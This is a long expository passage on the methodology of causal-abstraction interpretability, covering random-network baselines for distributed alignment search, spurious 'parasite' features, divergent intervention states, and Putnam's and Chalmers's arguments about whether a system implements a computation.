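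According to Arad and colleagues, the small network is active only during training, so the improvement may come from a better search for an ordinary linear map. These results therefore don't show that Llama encodes countries or languages non-linearly. The scores for country, language and the carried 1 are also all below 80%, far from the perfect fits that RevNets achieved on Pythia.

The competition doesn't replicate the Pythia experiments, because nobody submitted a method for IOI in this part and the benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model's accuracy is at least 75%. It therefore can't show whether the new methods would also find the variables in a model that can't do the task. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem as a warning about this and ask for more controls to make sure that a method finds variables in the model instead of learning them itself.

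*Roots for Verbs*, a talk at Heidelberg University, presents a different non-linear version of DAS, tested on sets of sentences designed to probe syntax. The method moves the base state part of the way towards the source instead of replacing coordinates outright. The move follows a shortest path in hyperbolic space, whose curved geometry suits tree-like structures. Because the geometry is fixed in advance, the method allows curved paths without allowing every invertible function. This may be a compromise between rotations and large RevNets, but a score from such a method still needs to be compared with the score on a network with random weights.

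### Spurious matches with linear maps

Even without non-linear maps, a trained language model can appear to use a variable it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English model that chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Their false algorithm chooses "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones.

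An example with two numbers shows how a rotation can link gender to the verb. The first number is the value of the new neuron, which is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The second is the value along the model's own direction for the verb, where negative gives "is" and positive gives "are". Then "The man next to the counter" might be (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5). The model correctly continues both with "is".

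We now assign the variable to the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes and swap the woman's value into the man's sentence. The two states differ by (2, 0), which projects onto the diagonal as (1, 1). Adding this to the man's state gives (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are", as the false algorithm requires. The gender neuron still has no outgoing connections, but the output changes because the rotation has turned a difference in gender into a change along the verb direction.

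In this example, a swap between two women would expose the mistake, because the swap changes nothing and the model still outputs "is", while the false algorithm requires "are". A test that only paired men with women would miss the mistake.

Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output, connected by the alignment map. Real language models already contain directions of both kinds, so no neuron has to be added. In trained models, DAS found parasite features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

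## What a random-network baseline can and cannot show

The high scores on untrained models suggest an argument against the swap test:

- An untrained network hasn't learned an algorithm for the task.
- The swap test can still give such a network a high score for one.
- A high score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

If random networks match the algorithm as well as a trained network does, a high alignment score is not evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm. The trained network may still run it, just as someone may be pregnant even if the test she took comes out positive for everyone.

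How much we learn from a score depends on how often networks with and without the algorithm reach it. Suppose we start out thinking a network has a 50% chance of having learned the algorithm, and 95% of networks that have learned it score above some threshold. If 90% of networks that haven't learned it also score above the threshold, a score above it raises the probability to only 51%. If 5% of them do, it raises the probability to 95%.

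Untrained networks can help us estimate how often an alignment map succeeds on networks that don't implement the algorithm. But the networks of this kind that matter in practice are trained ones that solve the task in a different way. An untrained network is a poor substitute for these because it can't do the task and has none of the structure that training produces.

### Why an untrained network scores at all

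An untrained network still contributes to the match, because random weights usually give different inputs different hidden states, which the later layers turn into different outputs. An alignment map can use these differences to reproduce the algorithm's answers, as it did for the small network that output *a* instead of *a* XOR *b*.

A high score on an untrained network therefore measures how much of the match the map can supply when the network provides only distinct hidden states and an output that depends on them. Testing on more swaps won't eliminate such scores. A trained network also has these two properties, so its score with the same map could come from a learned algorithm, the map, or both.

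Taken literally, the definition of causal abstraction is satisfied by an untrained network whenever a perfect map exists, whether or not the network has learned the algorithm. The test's positive result is therefore correct by that definition. But a researcher who wants to know what training has produced still needs to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

### Rotations on untrained networks

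The original DAS paper included an untrained baseline. Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on frozen networks with random weights, which got 50% on hierarchical equality. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the width of the hidden layers. DAS couldn't raise IIA at all in small networks, but IIA went up when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input.

Geiger and colleagues took this as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results from small networks support this interpretation better than those from large networks.

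For a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, the best IIA for the algorithm with both equalities was 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third. Small untrained networks stay near 50%, so the gap between trained and untrained networks is about 50 points in the first layer and zero in the third. The lack of a gap in the third layer isn't evidence that the equalities are gone, because a linear map does badly there even if the layer stores them neatly.

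Width matters partly because it gives the rotation more freedom. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles, while one of 1,600 has nearly 1.3 million. A wide layer of random ReLU neurons also computes many different non-linear functions of the input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any function, including a test of whether x1 is close to x2. A linear map on a very wide random layer can therefore do some of what a non-linear map does on a narrow one. Even when the map is restricted to rotations, how much it can contribute depends on the layer's width, so a baseline from a narrow network may be far too low for a wide one.

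*Interpretability at Scale* includes a baseline for a much larger model. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should answer "Yes" if the amount lies in the range and "No" otherwise. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters, answers correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms with Boundless DAS. The best IIA was 90% for an algorithm that checks the lower limit first and 86% for one that checks both limits separately. It was only 70% for an algorithm that computes the midpoint of the range and 72% for one that stores the range as a single unit.

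The researchers then trained maps on the first layer of an untrained model with the same architecture. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token position. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. At the better positions, the map pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The researchers could also push the model towards "dog" and "give".

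The two successful algorithms are well above 69%, and the two unsuccessful ones are barely above it. The comparison is rough because the chance level differs between algorithms. It also favours the trained model, because Alpaca's scores are the best across seven layers, while the search of the untrained model covered only its first layer and so had fewer chances of a lucky match.

The untrained model's map fell to 0% in two follow-up tests. One changed the prompts, for example by adding irrelevant text at the beginning. Alpaca's map for both limits still scored 83% there, so this test separates the trained model from the untrained one, much as the new names did for Pythia.

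The other follow-up applied the same map to a second untrained model with a different random seed, and the map failed. This failure is less informative, because a map fitted to one network's hidden states will usually fail on another network, even if both are trained and run the same algorithm. Measuring how often untrained models reach a given score requires training a new map on each of them.

### Null models elsewhere in interpretability

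In statistics, a null model describes what the data would look like if the effect of interest were absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes untrained networks as null models for interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

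Correcting for multiple tests solves the problem in the salmon study, but it wouldn't help with the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, because those scores are far above chance even on swaps the map had never seen. The paper describes these as the harder cases, in which an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a random network.

The paper's own experiments use probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the input from the hidden states. Probing already had an older safeguard, the control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. In one experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on BERT, an early transformer language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results for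 the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer.

In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the layers with chance therefore doesn't separate what the model has computed from what was in its input.

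In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Before any layer had run, the token vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The figure stayed somewhat higher with trained layers, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Training improved the model's representation of location, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

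In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers typically ask a language model to describe each feature, then check whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues did this for both trained and random Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

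The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random models' high scores therefore depend on the text reaching the network in a consistent form.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure, the number of different tokens that activate each feature, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained models had learned something that the usual score did not detect, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Likewise, when a trained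 and an untrained network both get an IIA of 100%, the trained one may have learned something that IIA does not detect.

### Running the comparison

A fair baseline gives the untrained network the same type and size of map, the same number of training swaps, and the same choice of layers and token positions as the trained one. If the researcher reports the best result from ten layers for the trained network, the baseline should also be the best result from ten layers.

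Equal training time may still not be enough for a fair comparison. If Sutter and colleagues had stopped their slow search on the untrained 31M Pythia model early, they would have seen a large gap between the trained and untrained models that came only from stopping early. Tuning the learning rate on the trained network and reusing it on the untrained one can have the same effect.

*The Dead Salmons* gives a simple formula for combining several untrained networks:

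p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of untrained networks)

Suppose a trained network has an IIA of 92%, and 2 of 20 untrained networks reach 92% or more. Then p is 3/21, or 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference. If none of the 20 reaches 92%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With a single untrained network, p can't be lower than 1/2, however large the gap, because one score can't show how much such scores vary.

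If the trained network and all 20 untrained ones score 100%, p is 21/21, or 1. The trained network may have learned the algorithm perfectly, but it cannot score higher than the others. This happens with Pythia-410M and an eight-block RevNet. With a linear map, the gap between the trained and untrained scores reappears. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the network and the map, and a researcher can eliminate it by choosing a large enough map.

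A small p-value doesn't imply a large gap between trained and untrained networks. If the trained network scores 100% and all 20 untrained ones score 99%, p is 0.048, but training accounts for only one percentage point.

Part of a gap between trained and untrained networks can also arise because the trained network can do the task. As in the IOI task, a map that carries only the algorithm's variable may be limited to 75% on an untrained network but reach 100% on a trained one. Separately reporting results for swaps that change the variable and swaps that leave it unchanged would reveal this effect.

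A similar distortion arises when a network must pick its answer from its whole vocabulary, which is why the untrained model in *Interpretability at Scale* could score 0% on a task where the only correct answers were "Yes" and "No". Restricting both networks to the permitted answers, as in the IOI experiments, removes this distortion.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise, because different comparison networks answer different questions.

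| Comparison network | What it shares with the trained one | What a gap can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting weights | Architecture | Anything that training changed |
| Weights redrawn at the trained scale | Architecture and typical size of the weights | Anything except the size of the weights |
| Trained token vectors, other weights redrawn | Architecture and vocabulary | What the layers in between have learned |
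| Earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Later training |

The choice of random baseline can affect the result. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights randomly redrawn at the trained scale resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its original starting weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who compares the trained model only with its starting weights might mistake the effect of this difference in scale for something the model has learned about language.

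A baseline with trained token vectors and random layers between them would also be useful in the IOI experiment with new names. An untrained Pythia model fails that test because nothing connects a name's input vector to its output vector. If a map still failed on this baseline, the trained model's success would have to depend on what its layers have learned. If the map succeeded, the trained vectors alone might be enough to pass the test.

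### Comparing checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints are closer to the final model than random weights are, so they make a better comparison. Suppose a checkpoint has already learned how common different tokens are but can't yet do IOI. If a map scores much higher on the final model than on that checkpoint, token frequencies can't explain the difference.

An early checkpoint may already contain part of the algorithm, so a small gap between its score and the trained model's is ambiguous. Scores also don't have to rise steadily during training. With the four-block RevNet, Pythia-410M's score dips at step 1,000, so using that checkpoint as the baseline gives a larger gap than using the starting weights. A baseline can also be too strict, as in the two smallest Pythia models, where random weights scored higher than fully trained ones. Plotting the score over many checkpoints, alongside the model's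 accuracy, avoids relying on any single checkpoint.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to compare late checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, on multi-digit addition. The variable was the 1 that may carry over into a given column. Dalton chose problems in which changing this carry should change only one digit of the answer. Swapping the carry produced exactly the predicted answer for 1 of 64 test pairs after supervised fine-tuning, and for 8 of 64 in the final model, after two further stages of training. Linear probes could decode the carries about equally well from both checkpoints.

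This comparison concerns only later training and includes no untrained network. A random baseline would add little, because its purpose is to catch scores that are high for the wrong reason, and 8 out of 64 isn't high. Dalton notes that the failure could have several explanations, including that the search was in the wrong place or that the assumption about how the model adds was wrong.

### What a gap leaves open

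A higher score on a trained network than on untrained ones is evidence that training has changed something that affects the swaps, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons* calls the removal of false discoveries on random networks "a low bar" for this reason, and gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The network still gives the right output with B switched off, which supports the explanation that A carries X to the output. The output is also right with A switched off, which supports the same explanation for B. Both explanations fit perfectly and would beat a random baseline by the same amount.

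We need another intervention to tell the explanations apart. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both nodes predicts every such case correctly.

In DAS, a random-network baseline can fail to distinguish between two algorithms. In the distributive-law task, RevNets scored near 100% for both algorithms on a network trained to run And-Or-And. Someone who looked only at the gap over the untrained networks would have had equal reason to accept both. Comparison with a network known to run the other algorithm reveals this problem.

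Even when the alignment map is a rotation, a perfect score on a trained network can be misleading about which variable the network stores. In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A rotation reached 100% IIA for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. They then found that the coordinates assigned to this variable could be split into separate records of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was storing the words at that point, and the entailment relation could still be computed from them later. Comparing the trained BERT's score with an untrained BERT's would not have revealed this, even if the gap had been large.

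For the equality variable in the small networks, the same search scored only 50% or 51%. The coordinates for "x1 equals x2" didn't contain a usable copy of x1, so there is much better support for calling the variable an equality.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compared maps for rival explanations of how a model chooses pronouns. A text might refer to a technician as "they", then mention a customer who is "she", and then return to the technician. The model could choose the next pronoun by remembering the technician's pronoun, by repeating the latest one, or by following a stereotype about technicians. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS to train a map for each explanation, then tested each map on data designed to isolate one of them.

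In Gemma-2-9B, the map for repeating the latest pronoun scored 99% on the data for its own explanation and 0% on the data for stereotypes. The maps for remembering and for stereotypes were never clearly distinct. Testing a map on another explanation's data helps show whether the maps do different things, but it can't replace an untrained baseline. Maps for different algorithms also do different things on a network that has learned neither algorithm, because each map is fitted to its own answers.

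A network with a known algorithm is a better stand-in than a random one for the trained networks of interest, because it can do the task and lacks only the algorithm under test. So far the examples are small, and their training placed each variable in its own group of neurons. For a language model, a closer comparison would be a copy of the same model trained with swaps to run a rival algorithm. The copy would keep the original's vocabulary and most of its other abilities, so a gap between the two would be harder to attribute to anything but the algorithm.

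## Whether the network or the map does the computing

Even with a perfect comparison network, it would be unclear whether the network or the map does the computing in a single swap. DAS fits the map to the algorithm's answers, so a flexible map may carry out the algorithm itself. The network would then only store the input and read out the answer, and a high IIA would reflect the map's computation.

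### One swap, step by step

The small network that outputs *a* instead of *a* XOR *b* can stand in for an untrained one, because it computes XOR correctly on only two of the four inputs. Its hidden states for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it outputs 1 if the first activation is positive.

Take Algorithm 1, which stores *a* in v and outputs v XOR *b*, with 00 as the source and 01 as the base. Both inputs have *a* = 0, so v keeps its value and the algorithm outputs 1. Without a swap, the network outputs 0 on 01, which is wrong. The swap goes like this:

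1. The network turns the source into (−1, 0) and the base into (−1, 1).
2. The map turns these into (1, 1) and (2, 2), numbers that identify the two inputs.
3. The swap combines them into (1, 2).
4. The inverse map sends (1, 2) to (2, −8). The first activation is positive because whoever built the map worked out that 0 XOR 1 is 1.
5. The network checks the sign of the first activation and outputs 1.

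Replacing a 0 with a 0 corrected the network's answer. The network carries out only steps 1 and 5, not step 4, where the XOR is computed. In step 1, a numbered list of the four inputs could replace the network.

An untrained Pythia model probably works in much the same way. The map extracts the two names and the pattern from the hidden states, and its inverse produces a state from which the random upper layers give the right name a higher score. Sutter and colleagues didn't examine how their trained RevNets work internally, so this is inferred from the scores.

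A map is a problem when it carries out a step that the algorithm assigns to the network, as in step 4, the last line of Algorithm 1. Computing something is not a problem in itself, since even a rotation multiplies activations and adds them up. The problem can also arise with trained networks, as in the third layer of the hierarchical equality network, where the RevNet has to compare the two equalities.

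In an ordinary run, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network alone computes the answer. The map can contribute only in mixed states, but those are the states meant to distinguish rival algorithms.

Researchers had the same worry about probes, since a powerful probe might learn the task itself. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test how the network uses its hidden states. Sutter and colleagues conclude that moving to causal abstraction doesn't by itself solve the problem.

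### New inputs

A map that has only memorised answers should fail on inputs outside its training data. The map in the proof would pass a test on such inputs, because it covers the held-out swaps as well as the training swaps. Testing on new inputs shows whether gradient descent found a map that generalises beyond its training data.

Sutter and colleagues want generalisation to play a crucial role because it separates understanding the model from memorising training patterns. But they acknowledge that their learned maps worked on unseen data, and they leave the question of why to future work.

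Part of the reason may be that an unseen sentence contains little that is new. With 100 names, there are 19,800 combinations of an ordered pair of names with one of the two patterns, but the map only has to learn how to raise each name's score and a rule for choosing between two names. Success on held-out sentences shows that the map isn't just a table with one entry per sentence, but it could still have one entry per name and the algorithm's rule built in.

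Withholding the names as well made the map for the untrained model fail, which suggests that the map did contain such entries. This test depends on the architecture, however, because some language models use the same matrix for a token's input and output vectors. This links the two vectors before any training, so a map might handle new names even when the model's weights are random.

More generally, passing tests on a finite set of inputs doesn't show that an algorithm matches the network on other inputs. If a network copies *a* to its output and ignores *b*, but *a* equals *b* in all the data, an algorithm in which *b* determines the output can pass every test on these data. It fails on the first input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. For any finite list of tested inputs, we can also imagine a second network that behaves identically on the list and differently on the next input.

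One reply is that an explanation can be acceptable even if it holds only under a stated condition, in this case that *a* equals *b*. Models do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and an explanation of the typical case is still useful. But stating the condition only makes the explanation's predictions correct. Even when *a* equals *b*, this network uses *a*, so the explanation still identifies the wrong input.

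### A map that has learned the task

An alignment map can pass the test on every new input and still do the computing itself. For example, a layer of a hierarchical equality network might hold the four objects and one more number, t, which is 1 if the correct output is True and −1 if it is False. The later layers use only t, so the network has already finished the task at this layer, and the objects no longer affect the output.

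The algorithm to match is "copy x1, then do everything else". Let g be the correct answer for the four objects, again written as 1 or −1. The map leaves the objects unchanged and replaces t with t − g, and its inverse adds g back. A single coupling step can implement this map.

If the base is (A, A, C, D), the correct output is False, so t and g are both −1 and the last latent coordinate is 0. We then take the x1 coordinates from a source that begins with B. The objects are now (B, A, C, D), for which the correct output is True, so the inverse map computes g = 1 and sets t to 1. The network outputs True, as the algorithm does. If we had copied the neurons for x1 instead, t would have stayed at −1 and the output would still have been False.

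This map gets an IIA of 100%, and it works for unseen objects because g is the rule for the task. The later layers never use x1. The map reads a leftover copy of the input, computes the answer, and records it. The RevNets that matched And-Or to a network trained to run And-Or-And may have done something similar with the traces of the left and right equalities.

### States that no input produces

If the map can compute only in mixed states, we could require those states to resemble ordinary ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues study how interventions violate this requirement. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of the intended class produce.

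Simple geometry makes divergence hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between states in a set always gives a state in that set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A rectangle aligned with the axes meets this condition, but a disc or a tilted rectangle doesn't.

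They then measured divergence for three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder. Their main measure was earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was.

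Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix, any change that the matrix sends to zero doesn't affect the result. More generally, a change is behaviourally null if adding it to any of the relevant states leaves the output the same. Such a change may still affect intermediate steps, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

In the harmful cases, an altered state activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, and three ReLU units, where a positive total means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and the third is always inactive. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states leaves the first two units at 0 and raises the third to 0.5. The network then outputs A, as the researcher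 intended, but only because of the third unit.

The change can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the example, the altered state still gives A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives a third class, C, even though natural inputs never produce C when that number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

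Their remedy is an extra training loss. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise any difference between the mixed state and this average. When they added a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS, the divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same.

On simulated hidden states from ten classes, training on the new loss alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was nearly the same with both losses, at 99.7% for the ordinary loss and 99.9% for the new one. Maps trained with the new loss also transferred better between a set of closely spaced classes and a set of widely spaced ones. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA after transfer. This supports the idea that divergence matters, at least in a small artificial setting. Grant and colleagues warn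 that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is lower.

### Would natural states block the construction?

The experiments used only linear maps, so they don't show what the remedy would do to a RevNet. For the construction in the proof, the answer depends on how strictly we apply the requirement.

Requiring every mixed state to be exactly the hidden state of some input blocks the construction, which is designed to place mixed states outside the set of natural ones. For the network that outputs *a*, this requirement lowers the best possible score for Algorithm 1 from 87.5% to 50%. The map can no longer correct wrong answers, because every state it may use gives one of the network's ordinary answers.

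On the original XOR network, Algorithm 1 still has a perfect map, with *a* as v's coordinate and *b* as the other. Algorithm 2, which stores *a* AND *b*, no longer has one. By the result on combinations of values, the four natural states would have to form a two-by-two grid, a single row or a single column. In a grid, 11 would share its v coordinate with another input, which is impossible because v is 1 only for 11. In a row or column, a swap either replaces the whole state or changes nothing, and neither fits Algorithm 2.

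The requirement separates two rival algorithms, but this result does not depend on how the network computes XOR. Each natural state leads to the network's ordinary answer for its input, so if the map is otherwise unrestricted, whether a perfect match exists depends only on the algorithm and those answers. The result is therefore the same for every network that solves XOR and keeps its four hidden states distinct.

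For hierarchical equality with three shapes, the strict requirement doesn't distinguish between the algorithms. Swapping x1 can produce the state for an input that combines the source's x1 with the base's other three objects. Swapping the left equality can produce the state for one that combines the source's first pair with the base's second pair. Both states are natural, and any network that solves the task gives the right answer for them. "Copy x1", the left-equality algorithm and the algorithm with both equalities therefore all have perfect maps at every input-injective layer. The map from the previous example also meets the requirement, because its mixed states are always natural.

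In practice, researchers measure how close a mixed state is to natural ones, which is a weaker test, and the construction can pass it. Small changes to a state leave the output the same, so we can place each mixed state as close as we like to a natural state with the right output, instead of far away at 2 and −2. A measure of average distance would then show almost no divergence.

The loss from Grant and colleagues is more specific, because its targets depend on the algorithm's variables. For Algorithm 1 on the XOR network, all 12 mixed cases have a target at which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For Algorithm 2, if we track both v and *a* OR *b*, 11 of the 12 do. The case with source 11 and base 00 has no such target, because no input makes *a* AND *b* true and *a* OR *b* false. In all the other cases, the loss would guide the map for either algorithm towards the algorithm's answers.

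With an untrained network, the same loss would make it harder for the map to match the algorithm. The loss's targets are natural states at which the network often gives the wrong answer, so staying close to them would conflict with matching the algorithm. It would be useful to test this by training a RevNet with this loss on an untrained Pythia model. The result might still be unclear if the two names have nearly equal scores, because a tiny move away from the target could then change which name scores higher.

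### Side effects of linear swaps

Swaps can produce misleading effects without any non-linear map. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example with three hidden neurons. With one choice of weights, the first and third neurons copy a number x, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output.

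With a base of 1 and a source of 3, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Their difference, (2, 0, 2), projects onto the diagonal between the first two neurons as (1, 1, 0), so swapping along that diagonal gives the mixed state (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3. Swapping the third neuron alone gives the same output. Anyone looking only at the outputs might conclude that the diagonal carries x to the output, although one of its two neurons is disconnected and the other is dormant. The parasite features described earlier work in a similar way.

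To detect this, Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap no longer has any effect. They also compare how much the states vary along the two parts, because a part that hardly varies on natural inputs is probably dormant.

In a 2024 reply, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap and depend on the definition of causality. The diagonal direction counts as a cause if a cause is anything whose change alters the output, but not if a cause has to be part of the route that ordinary inputs take. The second definition seems more relevant to the question of which algorithm a network runs on ordinary inputs.

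The training objective can add to the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) observe that swapping a learned part of a hidden state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 2 and one part has an effect of 6, the rest must contribute about −4. A training loss that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such a part, whether or not it isolates the variable any better.

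In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, DAS found a single direction just before the output for judging film reviews. Changing it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input. The pattern held across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS also found effects in places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

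Copying the whole state is a good reference because it involves no training, but it works only if the right answer after a swap is the source's own answer. In the XOR network with source 10 and base 01, both ordinary runs output 1, and so does copying the whole state, but Algorithm 1 requires 0 after the swap. Copying therefore can't show whether a 0 comes from the network or the map. The IOI task has the same problem because the right answer is always one of the base's names. The proof about adding up effects covers only orthogonal parts, so it doesn't apply to a RevNet.

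Removing the disconnected part is easier to carry over to non-linear maps. In the example of a layer that has finished its task, we can set the neurons for the four objects to zero before applying the map. The network's ordinary answers don't change, but the map can no longer recover x1, so the match fails. In the original XOR network, the output doesn't depend on the second activation. Setting that activation to zero produces the collisions described earlier, so neither Algorithm 1 nor Algorithm 2 has a perfect map any more.

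Once the unused information is erased, the theorem no longer guarantees a match, because the erasure breaks its input-injectivity assumption. But the test helps only if the later layers do not use some of the information in the hidden state. If they use all of it, there is nothing to erase, and the construction works as before. In a large language model, almost any direction may affect some output slightly, so a researcher would have to decide how small an effect to treat as zero.

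## What remains of the claim that a network implements an algorithm

Philosophers argued about maps that do the computing long before anyone trained one on a neural network. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. His target was the view that having a mind means running the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, that view implies that the rock has a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, went through the proof step by step and answered it.

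### Putnam's rock

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, A and B.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
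3. Say that the rock is in state a if its total state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b if it belongs to s2, s4 or s6.
4. Translate a as A and b as B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton would.
5. The rock's total state, together with the outside influences on it, determines what happens next. Being in a therefore causes the rock to move to b.

The same argument works for any other automaton without inputs. Only the grouping in step 3 changes, and whoever does the grouping copies it from the automaton's sequence of states. The maps for the XOR network depended on the algorithm's answers in much the same way.

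### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that a matching history is not enough. To implement the automaton, a system must move to a state that counts as B whenever it is in one that counts as A, however it got there. The rock fails this condition. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, it might have moved to a total state outside all seven sets, so the step from a to b isn't reliable. And if the automaton also has a rule that state C leads to state D, nothing in the rock corresponds to C, and the translation doesn't specify what the rock would do in such a state.

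Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the automaton's trace, the sequence of states on one particular run. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to read an algorithm's variables off the hidden states without intervening, as a probe does.

Chalmers showed that his objection is easy to get around. Suppose a system contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays in whatever position it starts in. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each dial position supplies a new series of states to stand for the automaton states that the actual run never reaches. Such a system meets the stricter condition for every automaton without inputs.

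Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to match, because the system has to give the right outputs. Putnam claimed that any system that does so implements the automaton, and Chalmers found that this is nearly true. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever it receives, and another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Now suppose the first machine also has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs. Each memory state identifies the inputs so far, so we can map it to the state the prime tester would be in after those inputs. By the definition Chalmers was using, the first machine then implements the prime tester.

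This result is close to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. The memory corresponds to input-injectivity, and the right outputs to correctness.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers turned to combinatorial state automata, in which a state is a list of components, like the squares on a tape, and the next value of each component may depend on all the others. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of component values.

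Adding a memory to each region no longer helps. Suppose three components have records a, b and c, and an input I turns [a, b, c] into [aI, bI, cI]. The first component's next value usually also depends on b and c, but the first region has no record of them. The false implementation works only if every region records the whole previous state, giving [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each record then roughly triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers concluded that false implementations of this kind are logically possible but no realistic system could be one.

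### The theorem against Chalmers's requirements

Requiring a network to support the right counterfactuals does not rule out the maps in the theorem. With these maps, the network matches the algorithm under every input-restricted intervention, including swaps in several layers at once. This is much stronger than matching a single history of states. A stricter requirement could also cover activations that no run or swap produces, which the theorem does not address.

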